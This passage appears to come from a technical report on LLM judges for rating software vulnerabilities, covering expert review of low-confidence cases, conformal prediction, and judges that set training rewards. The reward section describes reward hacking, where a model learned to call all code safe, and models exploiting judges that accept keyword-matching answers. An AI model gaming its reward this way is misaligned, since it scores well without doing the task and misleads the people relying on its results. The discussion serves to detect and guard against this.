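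Training a judge on analysts' choices could fail in the same way if the analysts have information the judge lacks. An analyst who has run the code may prefer a low rating because the attack did not work. If the judge gets only a written report, it can't learn to recognise attacks that don't work and may instead learn to give low ratings in general. Analysts who choose between assessments should have the same material as the judge, or the judge should get their test results.

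### Sending doubtful cases to people

A team can also leave the judge as it is and limit what it decides. Farr, Talty and colleagues (2025), in *Expert-in-the-Loop Systems*, had GPT-4o classify 1,096 Python functions, about 10% of them vulnerable. They then simulated sending the least certain cases to an expert. Their confidence score is the gap between the log probabilities of the model's two most likely answers:

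C = log P(most likely answer) − log P(second most likely answer)

If the model gives a function a 90% probability of "vulnerable" and 10% of "safe", the score is 2.2. A function at 55% and 45% scores only 0.2, so it would go to the expert first. The table shows F1 scores for different shares of functions sent to the expert, chosen either at random or by lowest confidence.

| Share sent to the expert | No examples, random | No examples, least confident | With examples, random | With examples, least confident |
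|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 10% | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| 25% | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| 50% | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| 75% | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.94 |

Without examples in the prompt, the confidence score was hardly better than choosing at random. With five vulnerable and five safe functions as examples, the score helped a lot, although the model alone was still very inaccurate. Examples of the specific type of flaw gave similar results. So a team should check on labelled cases whether a judge's confidence is informative before relying on it.

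The scores are useful only for ranking. Farr and colleagues write that they were commonly between 10 and 20. A score of 10 means that the model assigned its answer about 22,000 times the probability of the alternative, which is far too high for a model with an F1 of 0.18.

Farr and colleagues also assumed that the expert was always right, so their results are an upper limit. The two engineers who labelled the RiskyPy programs disagreed on a third of them, and people probably make more mistakes on the unclear cases that a judge passes to them. The judge's confident errors never reach the expert. Sending the expert a small random sample of confident verdicts would show how common such errors are and keep the measured error rates up to date.

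### Conformal prediction

A judge's confidence scores don't guarantee how often it will be wrong. *Conformal prediction* uses expert labels to provide such a guarantee. Kandalam, Duong and colleagues applied it in *OmniVul* to a collection of questions and answers about Linux vulnerabilities. GPT-4o wrote the answers from advisories, patches and mailing lists, and a model then scored them from 1 to 5 on qualities such as correctness. Two experts each spent about 50 hours checking the answers for 100 CVEs, and one of the researchers settled their disagreements.

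The method has four steps.

1. For each answer that the experts labelled, calculate the gap between the judge's score and the human score, ignoring its sign.
2. Sort the gaps from smallest to largest.
3. For 90% confidence, take the gap at position 0.9 × (K + 1), rounded up, where K is the number of labelled answers. With 100 answers, that is the 91st.
4. For a new answer, the interval is the judge's score plus or minus that gap, cut off at 1 and 5.

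If the 91st gap is 0.5 and the judge scores a new answer 4.2, the interval runs from 3.7 to 4.7. The guarantee holds if the new answer comes from the same source as the 100 labelled ones, because its gap is then equally likely to take any of the 101 positions in the combined list. The chance that it is no larger than the 91st gap is at least 91/101, or just over 90%. The guarantee doesn't depend on how good the judge is, but a bad judge gets wide intervals.

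For most of the 23 questions, Kandalam and colleagues found high scores and narrow intervals, partly because nearly all the answers were good. The human scores for root cause averaged 5.00, so a judge that always answered 5 would have matched them exactly. The experts' high agreement (an AC1 of 0.91) is also partly due to this lack of variety. For patch code, where GPT-4o's answers were sometimes incomplete, the judge's intervals were wider and the experts agreed less, with an AC1 between 0.63 and 0.68.

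A judge can make serious errors even when its interval has zero width. If it matches the experts exactly on 91 of 100 answers, the 91st smallest gap is zero, and so is the interval's width, even if the other nine scores are completely wrong. The guarantee also applies only to new answers that resemble the labelled ones. Kandalam and colleagues chose the 100 CVEs for their rich documentation, so the guarantee may not hold for poorly documented flaws.

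A severity judge could use the same method to decide which ratings to send to an analyst. Suppose the 90% gap for CVSS scores is 0.8. A judge's score of 8.0 gives an interval from 7.2 to 8.8, all within the high band, so the team might accept it automatically. A score of 7.3 gives 6.5 to 8.1, which could be medium or high, so an analyst should review it. The 90% applies to all flaws together, so the team would still need to check the error rate among the automatically accepted ratings.

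### When the judge sets the reward

A judge's mistakes matter more when it trains another model. In VULPO, the model in training writes eight answers about each function, and GPT-OSS-120B grades them against the CVE description and the patch. Training then makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely. Leaving aside a small penalty for bad formatting, the reward is:

R = 0.4 × verdict + 0.2 × location + 0.4 × reasoning

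The verdict scores 1 if the answer is right about the recorded flaw and −1 if it is wrong. Location and reasoning each score 0, 0.5 or 1, and count only if the verdict is right. Overall, a correct verdict with a useless explanation scores 0.4, and a perfect answer scores 1.

When Li and colleagues rewarded a model only for naming the correct CWE type, it learned to call all code safe, because that was easier than naming the right type. This is *reward hacking*, in which a model scores well without doing the intended task. VULPO counters it partly by giving more weight to vulnerable functions than to patched ones.

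A judge can create similar shortcuts. GPT-4.1 mini tended to accept answers that had the right keywords but the wrong cause, so a model trained on its verdicts might have learned to list keywords. GPT-OSS-120B did very well in the manual check, but the check used answers from the untrained model. Training reinforces whatever scores well, so the trained model may produce answers that exploit mistakes the judge rarely made before.

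This is why Li and colleagues brought in the second judge, Qwen3.5-122B, whose kappa with GPT-OSS-120B was 0.81. GPT-OSS-120B judged both versions right in 22.6% of pairs, and Qwen did so in 22.3%. The model is therefore unlikely to have mainly learned to exploit peculiarities of GPT-OSS-120B, because Qwen should then have scored it much lower.

A high kappa between the two judges doesn't rule out errors they share, because shared errors count as agreement. For example, both might accept an explanation that sounds like the CVE description but gets the cause slightly wrong. They also relied on the same kind of records, so a mistake in the patch or description could mislead both. Li and colleagues don't report Qwen's scores for the untrained model, so only one judge measured the improvement from 7.5% to 22.6%.

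Experts could test for errors that both judges miss by taking a random sample of the trained model's answers that both accepted and grading it without seeing the verdicts. If they found no mistakes in 200 answers, the error rate among all such answers would very probably be below 2%.

### Copying a team's mistakes

A judge fitted to one team's labels will learn the team's mistakes along with its expertise. If the analysts habitually underrate flaws that leak data, the judge will too, faster and on more reports. Testing the judge against the same team's labels will not reveal the problem, because its ratings will match them.

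The usual argument is that each team should set its own severity policy. A company whose servers restart within seconds may reasonably care less about crashes than a hospital does. A judge that averaged other organisations' preferences would be less useful to that company, even if more outsiders agreed with the ratings.

This reply is convincing when a label reflects policy, but not when it states a fact. If a working attack reaches a flaw, the flaw is reachable whatever the team's policy. Policy also doesn't excuse misreading a standard that the team says it follows, as many participants in Wunder and colleagues' survey misread Availability. Some labels reflect inconsistency rather than policy, like the ratings that people in the same survey changed when they scored a flaw again.

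A team can more easily tell its intended preferences from its mistaken assumptions when both are written down. If a written threat model says that the administration page is not on the public internet, a colleague can check whether that is true. Preference training spreads the same belief across millions of numerical weights, where nobody can easily find or correct it. Teams therefore have good reason to keep policy in text and to train mainly on questions that a test can settle. Outside experts could also label a small sample, and the team could then decide which of its disagreements with them were intended.

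The reply is weakest for ratings that a team publishes. A company's internal patching order mostly affects its own systems, but thousands of other organisations may rely on the CVSS score in its public advisory. Those organisations have different systems and priorities, so a judge that writes public scores should follow the common standard even where the company's analysts would prefer something else.
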